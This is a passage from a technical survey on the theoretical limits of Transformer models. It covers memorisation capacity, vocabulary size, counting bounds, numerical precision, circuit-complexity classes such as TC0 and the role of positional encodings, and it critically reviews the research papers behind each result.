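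Trained models store much less than their number formats would allow. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which can only be memorised, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found 2 bits using invented biographies, and 0.7 after reducing the trained weights to four bits each. A random-label test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8. The spread suggests that capacity depends a lot on the data and the training, so I would not treat any of these figures as fixed by the architecture. At 2 bits per parameter, an arbitrary yes-or-no function of three tokens would need about 60 trillion parameters.

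Basareh and colleagues' own experiments seem at first to show greater storage capacity, because most of the room for storing facts was in the table of token vectors. They trained one-layer models to recall random facts, each with a subject and a relation as input and an object as output, and searched for the narrowest model that got every fact right. Across 11 datasets, from 45 facts to 49,920, the required width $d$ grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. The attention and feed-forward weights, which number $12d^2 + 15d$, therefore grew very slowly too. But the vocabulary grew with the dataset, and each new token added a vector of $d$ trainable numbers.

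### What "impossible" means once length has a limit

An impossibility theorem may show that no fixed Transformer computes $f$ at every length, but the table still computes $f$ on every input of up to $N$ tokens. At bounded length, the useful question is therefore how large the model has to be.

PARITY is not in AC0, which means that constant-depth circuits for it need a number of gates that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. For any single length, though, a circuit of depth two (not counting NOT gates) recognises it. The circuit has one AND gate for each string with an odd number of 1s, which checks for exactly that string, and one OR gate that combines the results. This takes 524,288 AND gates for 20 bits, which is easy to build, and about $6 \times 10^{29}$ for 100 bits. Whether it matters that PARITY is not in AC0 therefore depends on the input lengths one cares about.

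### Why ordinary tasks need fewer bits

The count applies to typical functions, and the functions people want are very untypical. For example, a one-line program can check whether the second token is the same as the first, which is one of the $2^{2.5 \text{ billion}}$ yes-or-no functions of two tokens.

Less trivial rules also compress well. For example, a yes-or-no rule on three tokens might depend only on the category of each token. With 100 categories, listing the category of all 50,000 tokens takes about 350,000 bits, and a table over all triples of categories takes another million. That is about 90 million times fewer bits than an arbitrary rule on three tokens needs.

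Lin and colleagues argue that this is normal for data from the physical world, which often has symmetry, mostly local interactions, and a hierarchical structure. One of their examples is a function whose logarithm is a low-degree polynomial. With 260 yes-or-no inputs, a polynomial that uses only single inputs and pairs has 33,931 coefficients, compared with $2^{260}$ for an arbitrary function. However, part of their argument infers that the functions we care about must be a tiny subset from the fact that networks of feasible size work. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) accepts that the subset is small but finds it more interesting to ask how networks find the functions that work.

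Structure doesn't help a model store arbitrary associations, such as which stranger was born on which date. Storing them takes roughly as much capacity as the count predicts, which is why the experiments on memory capacity use random facts.

### Position codes in place of real vectors

A finite vocabulary can also make a universal approximation theorem false. Ma, Xu and Cai (2025, *Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers*) prove a case of this for in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

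Their model has a single attention layer and no feed-forward part. The prompt contains $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, followed by a query $x$. For the proofs, they replace softmax with a function $\sigma$ that acts on each score separately, such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero). The output is then

$$T(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \, \sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

up to a fixed matrix, where $w_i$ is a fixed linear transformation of $x_i$. This is also the formula for an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer of $n$ units, in which $w_i$ and $y_i$ are the weights into and out of unit $i$. The prompt is effectively a list of weights. If its tokens can be any real vectors, then some prompt approximates any given continuous function of $x$ on a compact domain, by the classical theorem about such networks.

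If the prompt uses a finite vocabulary without position codes, making it longer can only repeat units it already has. The output is therefore always a combination of the same $k$ functions, where $k$ is the number of distinct context vectors. No finite set of functions can be combined to approximate every continuous function.

In the softmax version, the output is a sum of $k$ exponentials divided by a positive number, so it is zero only where the sum is. A sum of $k$ exponentials with different exponents crosses zero at most $k-1$ times, so a sum of three crosses at most twice. Between 0 and 1, $\cos(4\pi x)$ swings between 1 and −1 and crosses zero four times. Any output within 0.1 of it would also have to cross four times, so no prompt of any length gets that close.

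The query in this theorem is still an arbitrary real vector. If the queries also came from the vocabulary, there would be only $k$ of them. A function on $k$ points of a line changes sign at most $k-1$ times, which $k$ exponentials can match, so the obstruction would disappear. The theorem assumes finite prompts and continuous queries, a combination that language models don't have.

Position codes restore universality by supplying new vectors. The token $x$ at position $j$ becomes $x + P(j)$, so the same word gives a different unit at each place in the prompt. Suppose that the set of all such sums is dense, which means that every real vector has sums arbitrarily close to it. Ma and colleagues then build the prompt like this:

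1. Choose an ordinary network that approximates the target, and take the first of its units, with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $a$.
2. Walk along the positions. Wherever some vocabulary token plus the code for that position lands close enough to $w$, put that token there.
3. At every other position, set $y = 0$, so that the position contributes nothing.
4. Choose $y$ at the useful positions from 1, −1 and $\sqrt{2}$ so that the total comes close to $a$. Three tokens with $\sqrt{2}$ and two with −1 give a weight of about 2.243, for example. Because $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, sums of this kind come as close as desired to any number.
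5. Repeat for the remaining units, further along the prompt.

The wait in step 2 can be very long. Suppose the vectors have ten coordinates between −1 and 1, and the construction needs a sum within 0.05 of the target in each coordinate. Covering that region takes at least $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$, different sums. With 50,000 tokens, that requires more than 200 million positions, even though 0.05 isn't a strict tolerance.

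Precision also has to be unlimited. A fixed number format has only finitely many codes, so positions eventually repeat them. The set of sums is then finite, and the impossibility proof applies again with a larger $k$. Rounding also breaks the fourth step. If the format keeps seven binary digits after the point, $\sqrt{2}$ and every weight the prompt can form become multiples of 1/128.

Ma and colleagues relax the density condition for two choices of $\sigma$. With ReLU, the sums only need to be dense between −1 and 1, because a larger outgoing weight makes up for a small incoming one. With an exponential, density near a single point is enough. The codes can then stay bounded, but there must still be infinitely many, packed arbitrarily close together. The exponential version subtracts nearly equal terms and magnifies the difference, so if two units are 0.001 apart, the outgoing weights have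 to be around 1,000. Weights that large take more than 700 prompt tokens per unit when no $y$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$.

These positive results do not cover softmax, and Ma and colleagues say that extending them would take more sophisticated techniques. Their density argument also fails for rotary encodings, which most released models use.

### More tokens than dimensions

In deployed models, the vocabulary size $m$ is far larger than the number of coordinates $d$ in each vector, which is typically a few thousand. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies how this mismatch affects a simple task, counting how often the last token occurs in a sequence.

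If $d \ge m$, counting is easy. Each token can have its own coordinate, with a 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and attention can average over all positions. For the sequence a a b b a c c d a, the average is (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9). Multiplying by the length gives the counts, and a small feed-forward network can then output the count for "a". The model needs to get the length separately, because the average gives only proportions.

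If $d < m$, the tokens can't all have separate coordinates, so some of their vectors overlap. When $m$ is at least $2d$, any $m$ unit vectors include two whose dot product is at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$ in absolute value. For $d = 64$ that is about 0.09, so 50 copies of one of those two tokens can shift the count of the other by more than four.

Yehudai and colleagues give another construction for $d$ larger than roughly $\log m$. Attention from the last position scores copies of the last token high and all other tokens low, so each of the $c$ copies gets a weight of about $1/c$. A flag marks the last position, and the layer outputs the weight on that flag, $1/c$. The feed-forward part then has to turn $1/c$ into $c$. Since 1/99 and 1/100 differ by only about 0.0001, telling all the possible counts apart takes a hidden layer whose width grows in proportion to the sequence length.

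A third option uses one coordinate with many digits instead of many coordinates. It numbers the tokens from 0 and represents token $k$ by $(n+1)^k$, where $n$ is the sequence length. Each count is at most $n$, so the sum over the sequence contains every count as a separate digit in base $n+1$. For a vocabulary of $m$ tokens, the coordinate needs about $m \log_2(n+1)$ bits, which is about half a million bits for 50,000 tokens and a length of 1,000.

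One theorem in the paper limits all such trades. The task is now to find how often the most frequent token occurs, using a single layer with $h$ heads and $p$ bits per number, followed by a feed-forward network of any size. Any such model must satisfy

$$d \cdot h \cdot p \ge \Omega(\min\{m, n\})$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". The proof splits the sequence between two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold a private list of $n$ bits. Alice writes token $s_j$ if her $j$-th bit is 1 and an unused filler token otherwise, and Bob does the same with his own fillers. A token then appears twice only if both have a 1 in the same place. A classic result says that they must exchange at least $n$ bits to find out whether that happens. But the attention layer only adds up numbers, so Alice could send Bob her part of each sum and let him finish the calculation. Those sums must therefore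 contain at least $n$ bits.

This kind of size requirement is needed when length is bounded, and it can be calculated for a specific layer. Take a single layer with 16 heads of 64 coordinates each and 16-bit numbers. For each head, Alice and Bob exchange 64 numbers for the weighted sum and two for the softmax denominator, which comes to 16,896 bits across all heads. This layer must therefore fail on some sequence of about 34,000 tokens if the vocabulary has more than about 51,000. Yehudai and colleagues point out that the argument applies only to one layer, because with a second layer every position can store part of the answer before the last position reads it.

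For deeper models, the paper gives a lower bound on the network's sensitivity, meaning how much its output changes per unit of change in its input. If all $m$ token vectors have $d$ coordinates and length at most $R$, at least two of them lie within $2R/(m^{1/d}-1)$ of each other, and the model has to turn that small difference into a large difference in the count. The paper's abstract attributes this to having more tokens than dimensions, but the formula constrains the vocabulary only when $m$ exceeds $2^d$. Otherwise it allows a distance of $2R$ or more, and no two vectors of length at most $R$ are further apart than $2R$. With 64 coordinates, the threshold is about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ tokens.

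The experiments do show a vocabulary effect at much smaller sizes. Yehudai and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch with 16, 32 or 64 coordinates, sequences of 50 to 200 tokens, and vocabularies of 16 to 512. The error relative to the expected count rose steadily with the vocabulary until it was no better than guessing the average. Wider models, and models with more layers and heads, reached that point at larger vocabularies. This looks more like a gradual loss of accuracy than the sharp transition at $d = m$ that they describe. The sensitivity bound can't explain the effect, because all of these vocabularies are far below $2^{16}$.

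They also tested whether a model trained on 32 tokens could count new ones. The standard model could not, because the vector for an unseen token keeps its random initial values. Models that represented each token by its numerical value, or by a fixed random vector, succeeded.

Their tests of pretrained models are less relevant to this mechanism. The tests covered four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, sequences of at most 30 items, and at most eight distinct items. Errors grew with length, but crowding is an unlikely cause because eight items fit easily into vectors with thousands of coordinates.

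### Fewer tokens than dimensions

The opposite mismatch came up in 2021, when researchers were applying Transformers to images and proteins with very small vocabularies. *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?* (Wies, Levine and colleagues, 2021) showed that a small vocabulary wastes width. The rank of the table of token vectors (the number of independent directions it spans) can't exceed the vocabulary size, so a protein model with 33 tokens and 1,280 coordinates per vector starts with at most 33 useful directions.

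Their theorem uses separation rank. If the input positions are split into two halves, the model's output can be written as a sum of products, where one factor depends only on the first half and the other only on the second. The separation rank is the smallest number of products needed. If the rank is 1, the model can only relate the two halves by multiplying a score for each. For $L$ layers of width $d$, the logarithm of this rank is at most about $L \cdot \min\{r, d\}$. Once $d$ reaches $r$, extra width doesn't raise the bound, but extra layers still do.

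The proof leaves out softmax and the feed-forward parts, which makes the network a polynomial. This matters because those parts could create directions that the token table lacks, so Wies and colleagues also trained complete language models. They compared models of 24 and 48 layers with equal numbers of parameters, using vocabularies of 257, 500 and 2,000. The deeper models began to outperform the shallower ones at about the point where the shallower models' width reached the vocabulary size. Since a smaller vocabulary also means that a fixed window covers less text, they ran a control with 2,000 tokens and a table of rank 500, and the crossover came at a width of 504.

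This mostly no longer matters for text models, because their vocabularies are much larger than their widths. It would matter again for a very wide model that reads raw bytes, which have only 256 possible values.

### A language that is easy to express and hard to learn

A large vocabulary also creates a mismatch at the output, where the model turns a vector of $D$ numbers into a score for each of $V$ tokens. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if $D$ is too small, no choice of weights can match every set of next-token probabilities. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, show that two dimensions are still enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any accuracy and for any vocabulary size. One way to do this is to place the tokens' output vectors at different points on a circle and point the model's final vector at the most likely token's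 vector. That token's probability gets closer to 1 as the final vector gets longer.

This construction also needs high numerical precision. With 131,072 tokens evenly spaced on the circle, the best score beats its neighbour's by about one part in a billion, so the final vector needs a length of around nine billion to make the two scores differ by 10. A few hundred dimensions are enough to avoid this problem. In 576 dimensions, one can choose 131,072 vectors of length 1 so that no two have a dot product above 0.29, and a final vector of length 25 then gives the right token more than 99% of the probability.

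Godey and Artzi used exactly that many dimensions to test whether training finds such a solution. They invented a language, SpamLang, in which every sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated 64 times, so the model only has to copy after the first symbol. They trained a Transformer with 106 million parameters, not counting the token vectors, on 41 million tokens of SpamLang, for vocabulary sizes from 1,024 to 131,072.

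Learning got harder as the vocabulary grew. Models with 16,384 symbols repeated the starting symbol correctly. Models with 32,768 repeated it for a while and then drifted, and models with 131,072 produced near-random symbols. At the largest sizes, none of the learning rates tested made training converge properly. The same architecture can express the solution at all these sizes, so the failure lies in training.

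Godey and Artzi blame how the training signal travels backwards. For each prediction, the loss gives a correction to all $V$ scores, but only its projection onto $D$ dimensions reaches the rest of the network. In five families of pretrained language models, they found that the lost part was 95 to 99% as large as the full correction.

SpamLang alone doesn't establish that explanation, because the total amount of training data was the same for every vocabulary size. A run contains 640,000 sequences, which is 625 per symbol when there are 1,024 symbols but only about five when there are 131,072. Godey and Artzi point out that each symbol still appears roughly 300 times in the larger vocabulary, but those repetitions occur within a handful of sequences. Part of the difficulty may be that five sequences are too few to learn a good vector for a symbol.

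In another experiment, they trained eight language models with about 2 billion parameters on the same 11 billion tokens of web text, with the same vocabulary, and varied only the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the lowest-rank model reached after all 11 billion. The number of examples per token can't explain that gap. But a low-rank output layer also restricts which probabilities a model can express, so these runs do not show how much of the gap comes from the lost training signal.

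## Numerical precision: how many bits the constructions need

Several of the constructions above store a lot of information in the digits of a single number. Yun and colleagues gave every possible sequence its own numerical code, and one way of counting tokens kept a separate tally in each digit. Siegelmann and Sontag had already used this technique, before Transformers existed, in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) to prove that a recurrent network can carry out any computer program. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a fixed-length list of numbers, its state, by the same rule at every step.

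### A stack inside one number

In Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, adds the input and some constants, and applies a function $\sigma$ that clamps every result to the range from 0 to 1. The network must simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has finitely many internal states and an unlimited tape. Siegelmann and Sontag split the tape at the position the machine is reading and treat the two halves as stacks, which are lists that change only at the top. Moving along the tape takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other.

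Each stack of 0s and 1s becomes one number $q$, written in base 4. A stored 0 becomes the digit 1, a stored 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top of the stack comes first after the point. An empty stack is 0. The stack operations are then simple arithmetic:

- Pushing a bit $b$ replaces $q$ with $q/4 + b/2 + 1/4$.
- Reading the top bit means computing $\sigma(4q - 2)$.
- Popping a top bit $b$ replaces $q$ with $4q - 2b - 1$.
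- $\sigma(4q)$ is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 if it isn't.

Pushing 1, then 0, then 1 onto an empty stack changes the number encoding the stack from 0 to 0.75, then 0.4375, then 0.859375, which is 0.313 in base 4. To read the top, the network computes $4 \times 0.859375 - 2 = 1.4375$, which clamps to 1. Popping that 1 gives $3.4375 - 3 = 0.4375$, the number before the last push. The next reading is $4 \times 0.4375 - 2 = -0.25$, which clamps to 0, and two more pops bring the number back to 0.

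In base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, a top symbol of 0 keeps $q$ below 1/2 and a top symbol of 1 keeps it at 3/4 or above, however deep the stack is. In binary, a stack with 1 on top could be exactly 1/2, and a stack with 0 on top could be 0.011…1, which approaches 1/2 as the stack gets deeper. No continuous network with fixed weights can separate the two cases at every depth. Binary would also give an empty stack the same value as a stack of 0s.

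With exact fractions, a network of 1,058 units can run any program this way. With rounded numbers, the stack is shallow because each symbol takes two bits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits (23 stored and an implicit leading 1), so it holds 12 symbols. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has 8 significant bits, so it holds 4.

In bfloat16, the fifth push fails differently for 1s and 0s. Five 1s should be encoded as 1023/1024, which rounds to 1. Popping a 1 then gives $4 - 3 = 1$, so the stack behaves as if it held endless 1s. Five 0s should be encoded as 341/1024, which rounds to the encoding of four 0s, so the fifth push has no effect.

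Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, argued early on for studying networks without this kind of memory. They put the limit for 32-bit numbers at roughly 15 zeros, slightly more than the digit count allows, and noted that engineers were already using 4-bit weights. They also thought training was unlikely to find such carefully balanced constructions.

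Under finite precision, LSTMs and GRUs differ in their ability to count, though many people considered the two recurrent designs nearly equivalent. An LSTM can count by adding 1 to a stored number at each step, whereas a GRU keeps its state between −1 and 1 and cannot count reliably. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) trained both on strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM stayed correct up to $n = 256$, while the GRU began accepting strings with one extra b at $n = 39$.

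An LSTM's counting is limited too, because rounding stalls a 32-bit floating-point counter at 16,777,216. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the regular languages, because a hidden state of fixed size and precision can take only finitely many values.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) implements the stack encoding. One version uses base 40 and 64-bit numbers. Each pop multiplies any rounding error by 40, which leaves about nine reliable pops, enough to check balanced brackets in strings of length 8. The library also includes a Transformer that uses only entries of 0 or 1 to simulate Turing machines. It writes positions in binary across many coordinates and uses attention to look up old symbols, so 32-bit arithmetic is enough.

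### What a Transformer needs precision for

A Transformer keeps a vector for every position, so its memory grows with the input even if each number has only a few bits. But its number of layers is fixed, so a Transformer that answers in one pass can only do a fixed number of operations in a row, whereas a recurrent network can pop a stack once per step for as long as it runs. Packing a whole string into one number is therefore much less useful to a Transformer, unless it can unpack the string all at once.

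The results below cover string recognition in a single pass, without chain of thought, and classify models by how the number of bits per number grows with the input length $n$. Constant precision means the same number format for every length. Logarithmic precision means the number of bits is proportional to $\log n$, so each doubling of the length adds a fixed number of bits. Twenty bits are enough to number a million positions. Polynomial precision allows, for example, $n^2$ bits, or a million bits per number for a thousand tokens.

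### Constant precision

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, found exactly which languages a softmax Transformer recognises at constant precision. Their model has no positional encoding and uses a strict mask, so each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself. The model gives its answer at an end marker that follows the string.

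These models recognise the languages that a small logic can define. A formula in this logic is true or false at each position. The simplest formulas state which symbol stands at the position, and "and" and "not" combine formulas. There is a single temporal operator, P for "past": $\mathrm{P}\psi$ is true wherever $\psi$ was true at some earlier position. A string belongs to the language if the formula is true at the end marker. Some examples for strings of a's, b's and c's:

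- $\mathrm{P}\,a$ defines the strings that contain an a.
- $\mathrm{P}(c \wedge \mathrm{P}(b \wedge \mathrm{P}\,a))$ defines the strings with an a, a later b and a still later c.
- $\mathrm{P}(a \wedge \neg\mathrm{P}(a \vee b \vee c))$ defines the strings that start with an a, since it requires an a with nothing before it.

No formula in the logic defines the set of strings that end with an a. Li and Cotterell explain this limit with automata, machines that read a string while moving between finitely many states. The logic defines exactly the languages recognized by automata that never return to a state after leaving it. An automaton that tracks the latest symbol has to return to earlier states, and so does one that recognizes PARITY or balanced brackets, even when the brackets aren't nested.

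This limit depends heavily on how the model gets information about order. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) proves a matching theorem for models in which each position attends only to the $k$ positions before it. The operator in that theorem looks back at most $k$ places. With $k = 1$, the end marker attends only to the last symbol, so the model can easily recognise strings that end with an a, but a fixed number of such layers can't detect an a that occurred far back.

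#### From model to formula

In a finite number format, each coordinate can take only finitely many values. Li and Cotterell's proof uses one formula for each coordinate and value, true at exactly the positions where the coordinate has that value. The feed-forward part is then a finite look-up table, expressible with "and" and "not". Attention is the difficult part because it sums terms from any number of positions.

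The sum in the denominator of softmax has no negative terms, so it never decreases as terms are added, and it takes only finitely many rounded values. A formula can represent it by counting up to a fixed threshold. For example, $\mathrm{P}(\psi \wedge \mathrm{P}\psi)$ is true if $\psi$ held at least twice.

The weighted sum of the values can go up and down, so the proof needs another argument. The attention weights add up to one, and each non-zero weight is at least $f$, the smallest positive number in the format, so at most $1/f$ positions can have non-zero weight. In the 8-bit format E4M3, $f$ is 1/512, so the limit is 512 positions. It is about 16.8 million in half precision and more than $10^{38}$ in single precision. A sum with a bounded number of terms has finitely many cases, which a formula can list.

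This step requires the weights to sum to one, and rounding can prevent that. If a machine adds the denominator from left to right in E4M3, a long sum of 1s stops growing at 16. Each weight is then 1/16, even when there are more than 16 positions. The theorem therefore applies better to hardware that computes the denominator accurately than to hardware that rounds after each addition in a very small format.

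#### From formula to model

The other half of the theorem constructs a Transformer for every formula. The natural way to compute $\mathrm{P}\psi$, which is to attend equally to all earlier positions where $\psi$ is true and check whether the result is above zero, fails when there are too many such positions. Every weight then rounds to zero, and the model computes $\mathrm{P}\psi$ as false even though $\psi$ held earlier.

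Li and Cotterell get round this with a second layer. The first layer computes the faulty version of $\mathrm{P}\psi$. Its feed-forward part then marks the positions where $\psi$ is true and the faulty version is also true. The very first occurrence of $\psi$ doesn't get a mark, and neither do occurrences so late that the weights have vanished. That leaves a bounded number of marks, so the second layer can attend to all of them safely. Here is their example with a format so coarse that attention can cover only one position:

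| | Position 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\psi$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer's attempt at $\mathrm{P}\psi$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| Marks: $\psi$ and the attempt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer: is there an earlier mark? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attempt or second layer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is correct everywhere. The first layer covers the positions where few occurrences came before, and the second layer covers the rest.

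An earlier result had left open whether constant-precision softmax Transformers could count. Yang and Chiang showed in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) that a temporal logic with counting can describe any such Transformer with a mask. The logic corresponds to C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can run as softmax Transformers of higher precision. Li and Cotterell proved that constant-precision models can count only up to a fixed limit.

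For a single-precision model, that limit is far beyond any context window, so the theorem's mechanism has little to do with practical failures. Li and Cotterell's trained models did fail on the languages the theorem excludes, but the strings had at most 500 symbols, too few to force any attention weight to vanish.

### Logarithmic precision

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that Transformers with logarithmic precision recognise only languages in TC0, the class decided by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. Merrill and Sabharwal argue that logarithmic precision is more realistic than unlimited precision. For an input of length $n$, a number with $c \log n$ bits can store a few positions but not the whole input.

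The proof turns the model into a circuit. A vector of $c \log n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible values, so a table of any function of that vector has $n^c$ rows. A shallow circuit can implement the table with one AND gate per row and one OR gate per output bit. If 1,000 tokens have vectors of 20 bits each, the table has about a million rows, or roughly $n^2$. Attention scores and feed-forward parts become tables of this kind, and the circuit evaluates them for all positions at once. Only the sums over positions need majority gates. Each layer adds constant depth, so a model with a fixed number of layers becomes a constant-depth circuit.

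The circuits are also uniform, because a program with very little memory can generate the circuit for length $n$. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) later showed that an even simpler program is enough.

Researchers believe that many problems lie outside TC0, but no one has proved it for most of them. One example is evaluating a formula such as "(0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1)". A Transformer can check that the brackets match, but it can't evaluate formulas of every length unless TC0 equals a class that most researchers consider larger. Merrill and Sabharwal list others, including solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a given grammar generates a given sentence.

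The bound also concerns only long inputs. A deployed model might use vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers, or 65,536 bits per vector. For a million tokens, that is about 3,300 times $\log_2 n$, so the proof's tables would have around $n^{3300}$ rows. This is still polynomial, so the theorem holds, but it doesn't rule out any particular problem at the input lengths people use. Merrill and Sabharwal make the same reservation about short inputs, and also note that the theorem doesn't cover models that read their own output.

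One construction is a Transformer that evaluates any TC0 circuit written out in its input, so it could solve any problem in the class if someone supplied the right instructions. This doesn't show that Transformers can recognise everything in TC0 without such instructions.

### Polynomial precision

The table argument fails with more bits, because an $n$-bit number has $2^n$ possible values. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that softmax Transformers with polynomial precision are still in TC0. His proof uses circuits that do the arithmetic directly instead of looking up results in a table. TC0 circuits can add or multiply $n$ numbers, and divide two, even if each number has polynomially many bits. They can compute the exponential in softmax by adding the first terms of its power series, with the number of terms proportional to the number of bits.

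Chiang goes further for average-hard attention, which divides the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. If the model's weights are rational numbers and it has no layer normalisation, it needs no rounding. An exact value after $L$ layers takes on the order of $p\,n^L$ bits, where $p$ is the number of bits in a position code. This is polynomial in the input length $n$ because the number of layers is fixed.

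Unlike Li and Cotterell, Chiang adds the $n$ terms exactly and rounds once at the end, as Merrill and Sabharwal do. Li and Cotterell build on a 2024 analysis by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, who argued that theorists should round after each addition. Rounding once at the end gives a rough count of any number of 1s, but with rounding after each addition the sum eventually stops growing.

Because the rounding rule can affect what a model can do, Chiang also gives a version of the theorem that doesn't mention precision. Suppose an exact softmax Transformer accepts a string when its output is positive and rejects it when negative, and the output is always at least $2^{-n^k}$ from zero for some fixed $k$. Then its language is in TC0. The weights must be numbers whose digits a simple program can generate, such as fractions. Otherwise the theorem would also cover the uncomputable language based on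 Chaitin's constant.

In practice, the precision a model needs depends on its margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the others. Chiang notes that a number of bits logarithmic in the input length $n$ is enough to keep the final error below $1/n^k$. If the margin is larger than that, extra bits don't change the model's decisions.

### What matters beside precision and depth

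All these TC0 bounds are upper limits, and there is a reason why ordinary Transformers may not reach them. An attention layer compares pairs of positions, so the amount of work it does grows roughly like $n^2$, whereas TC0 allows circuits with $n^3$ or $n^{10}$ gates. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, close this gap by padding, which means adding filler tokens to the input so that the model has more positions to compute with. With polynomially many fillers, they found exact answers:

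- At constant precision, padded Transformers with a fixed number of layers recognise exactly the languages in AC0.
- At logarithmic precision or more, they recognise exactly the languages in TC0.

These models therefore need growing precision to recognise PARITY or MAJORITY. Even vectors of polynomial width don't remove this need, because a model with constant precision still can't count without limit. Growing precision can, however, make up for constant width.

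Repeating a block of layers about $\log n$ times also gives the model the power of circuits whose depth grows like $\log n$. It can then determine whether a path connects two nodes in a graph, even at constant precision.

Within this setting, the classes are the same whether attention is softmax or average-hard, vectors are narrow or wide, and precision is logarithmic or polynomial. The only condition is that precision times width must be at least of order $\log n$, so that there are enough bits to give each position a unique encoding. For a million tokens this means around 20 bits, which could be five numbers of four bits. The vectors in deployed models have thousands of times that many bits.

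These results are compatible with Li and Cotterell's theorem, which limits constant-precision models to much less than AC0, because that theorem covers one fixed model without position codes. Svete and colleagues study families with a different model for each input length. At constant precision, the vectors in these models get wider as the input grows so that every position can have its own code. Their results for softmax also let the sharpness of attention depend on the length. Unpadded models are conjectured to fall short of the full classes, and the upper bounds apply to them either way.

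In the TC0 constructions, only the activations, the numbers that the model computes from its input, need growing precision. The weights can stay at low precision, which is encouraging for engineers, who most often compress the weights.

### Exactly how many bits

The classes above can't distinguish 16 bits of precision from 15. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) proves that a single bit can matter for a Transformer with one layer and one head whose values are single numbers. To decide whether two strings of $m$ bits are equal in fixed-point arithmetic, where numbers are evenly spaced, this model needs $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ bits of precision, and that many are enough. For example, it can compare 31-bit strings with 16 bits of precision but not with 15.

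The impossibility half uses the same argument as Yehudai and colleagues' bound for counting, except that Alice and Bob each hold one string. They must exchange at least $m$ bits to be sure the strings are equal. Alice's shares of the weighted sum and the softmax denominator are two $p$-bit numbers, so $2p$ must be at least $m$.

The construction fully uses both numbers, comparing the first halves of the strings with the weighted sum and the second halves with the denominator. For example, suppose $m = 5$ and $p = 3$, which allows whole numbers from −3 to 3. If the first string is 10110, its first three bits, 101, are 5 in binary and its last two, 10, are 2.

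1. The weighted sum computes the first string's leading part, minus the second string's, plus 1. This gives 1 if the leading parts are equal.
2. The denominator flips the bits of the first string's ending, which turns 2 into 1, and adds the second string's ending. If the endings are equal, this gives $1 + 2 = 3$.
3. If the second string is 10111, the denominator is $1 + 3 = 4$, which overflows. If it is 11010, the weighted sum is $5 - 6 + 1 = 0$. The feed-forward part can detect either case.

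Both steps rely on the promise that the first string, read as a number, is never larger than the second. Otherwise the weighted sum could exceed 1 or the denominator could fall below 3. The number 5 is also out of range, so the construction adds tokens that shift the partial sums back into range, and it splits the leading bit between two tokens. The one-bit threshold therefore holds only for a particular arrangement of the input. If the input is just the two strings followed by zeros, Chakrabarti and colleagues can show only that $p$ bits of precision are enough for strings of $2p - 3$ bits and that $p - 2$ bits are not.

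The limit is much looser for real layers. For the 16-head layer that illustrated the counting bound, the argument rules out only strings longer than 16,640 bits. Like the counting bound, it applies only to a single layer, and there is no comparable theorem for deeper models.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained small one-layer models with two heads and four-dimensional vectors in 32-bit arithmetic, then reduced the precision. On 100-bit strings, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% at 8 bits, 71% at 6 bits and 59% at 4 bits; guessing gives 50%. They consider this consistent with their theory, which requires $10p$ to be at least $m$ for these models. But the 8-bit model got 94% even though the bound rules out a perfect score, and on 15-bit strings the 4-bit model got only 72% even though the bound allows one. Much of the loss probably comes from rounding weights that training had tuned for higher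 precision, but further training at low precision raised the 72% only to 78%.

They also suggest that the theorem helps explain why BERT loses accuracy on language tests when engineers compress it, for example from 84% to 80% with 8-bit activations. This inference is weak because BERT has many layers, and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is a very different task from comparing two strings bit by bit.

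## Positional encodings that give every position a distinct code

Many of the constructions above use much of their precision to number positions. They need the numbers for tasks such as "copy the token that followed the second a". The answer is c for the string a b a c and b for a c a b. The two strings contain the same tokens, so an encoder without position codes gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong. The two a's within each string also have identical vectors at every layer, so a position that attends to one must give the other the same weight and can't single out the second.

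With position codes, a transformer can find the token after the second *a* in a few look-ups. At each *a*, it checks whether exactly one other *a* has a smaller position number. At each token, it also looks up the token one place before. The answer is the token whose previous token is the second *a*.

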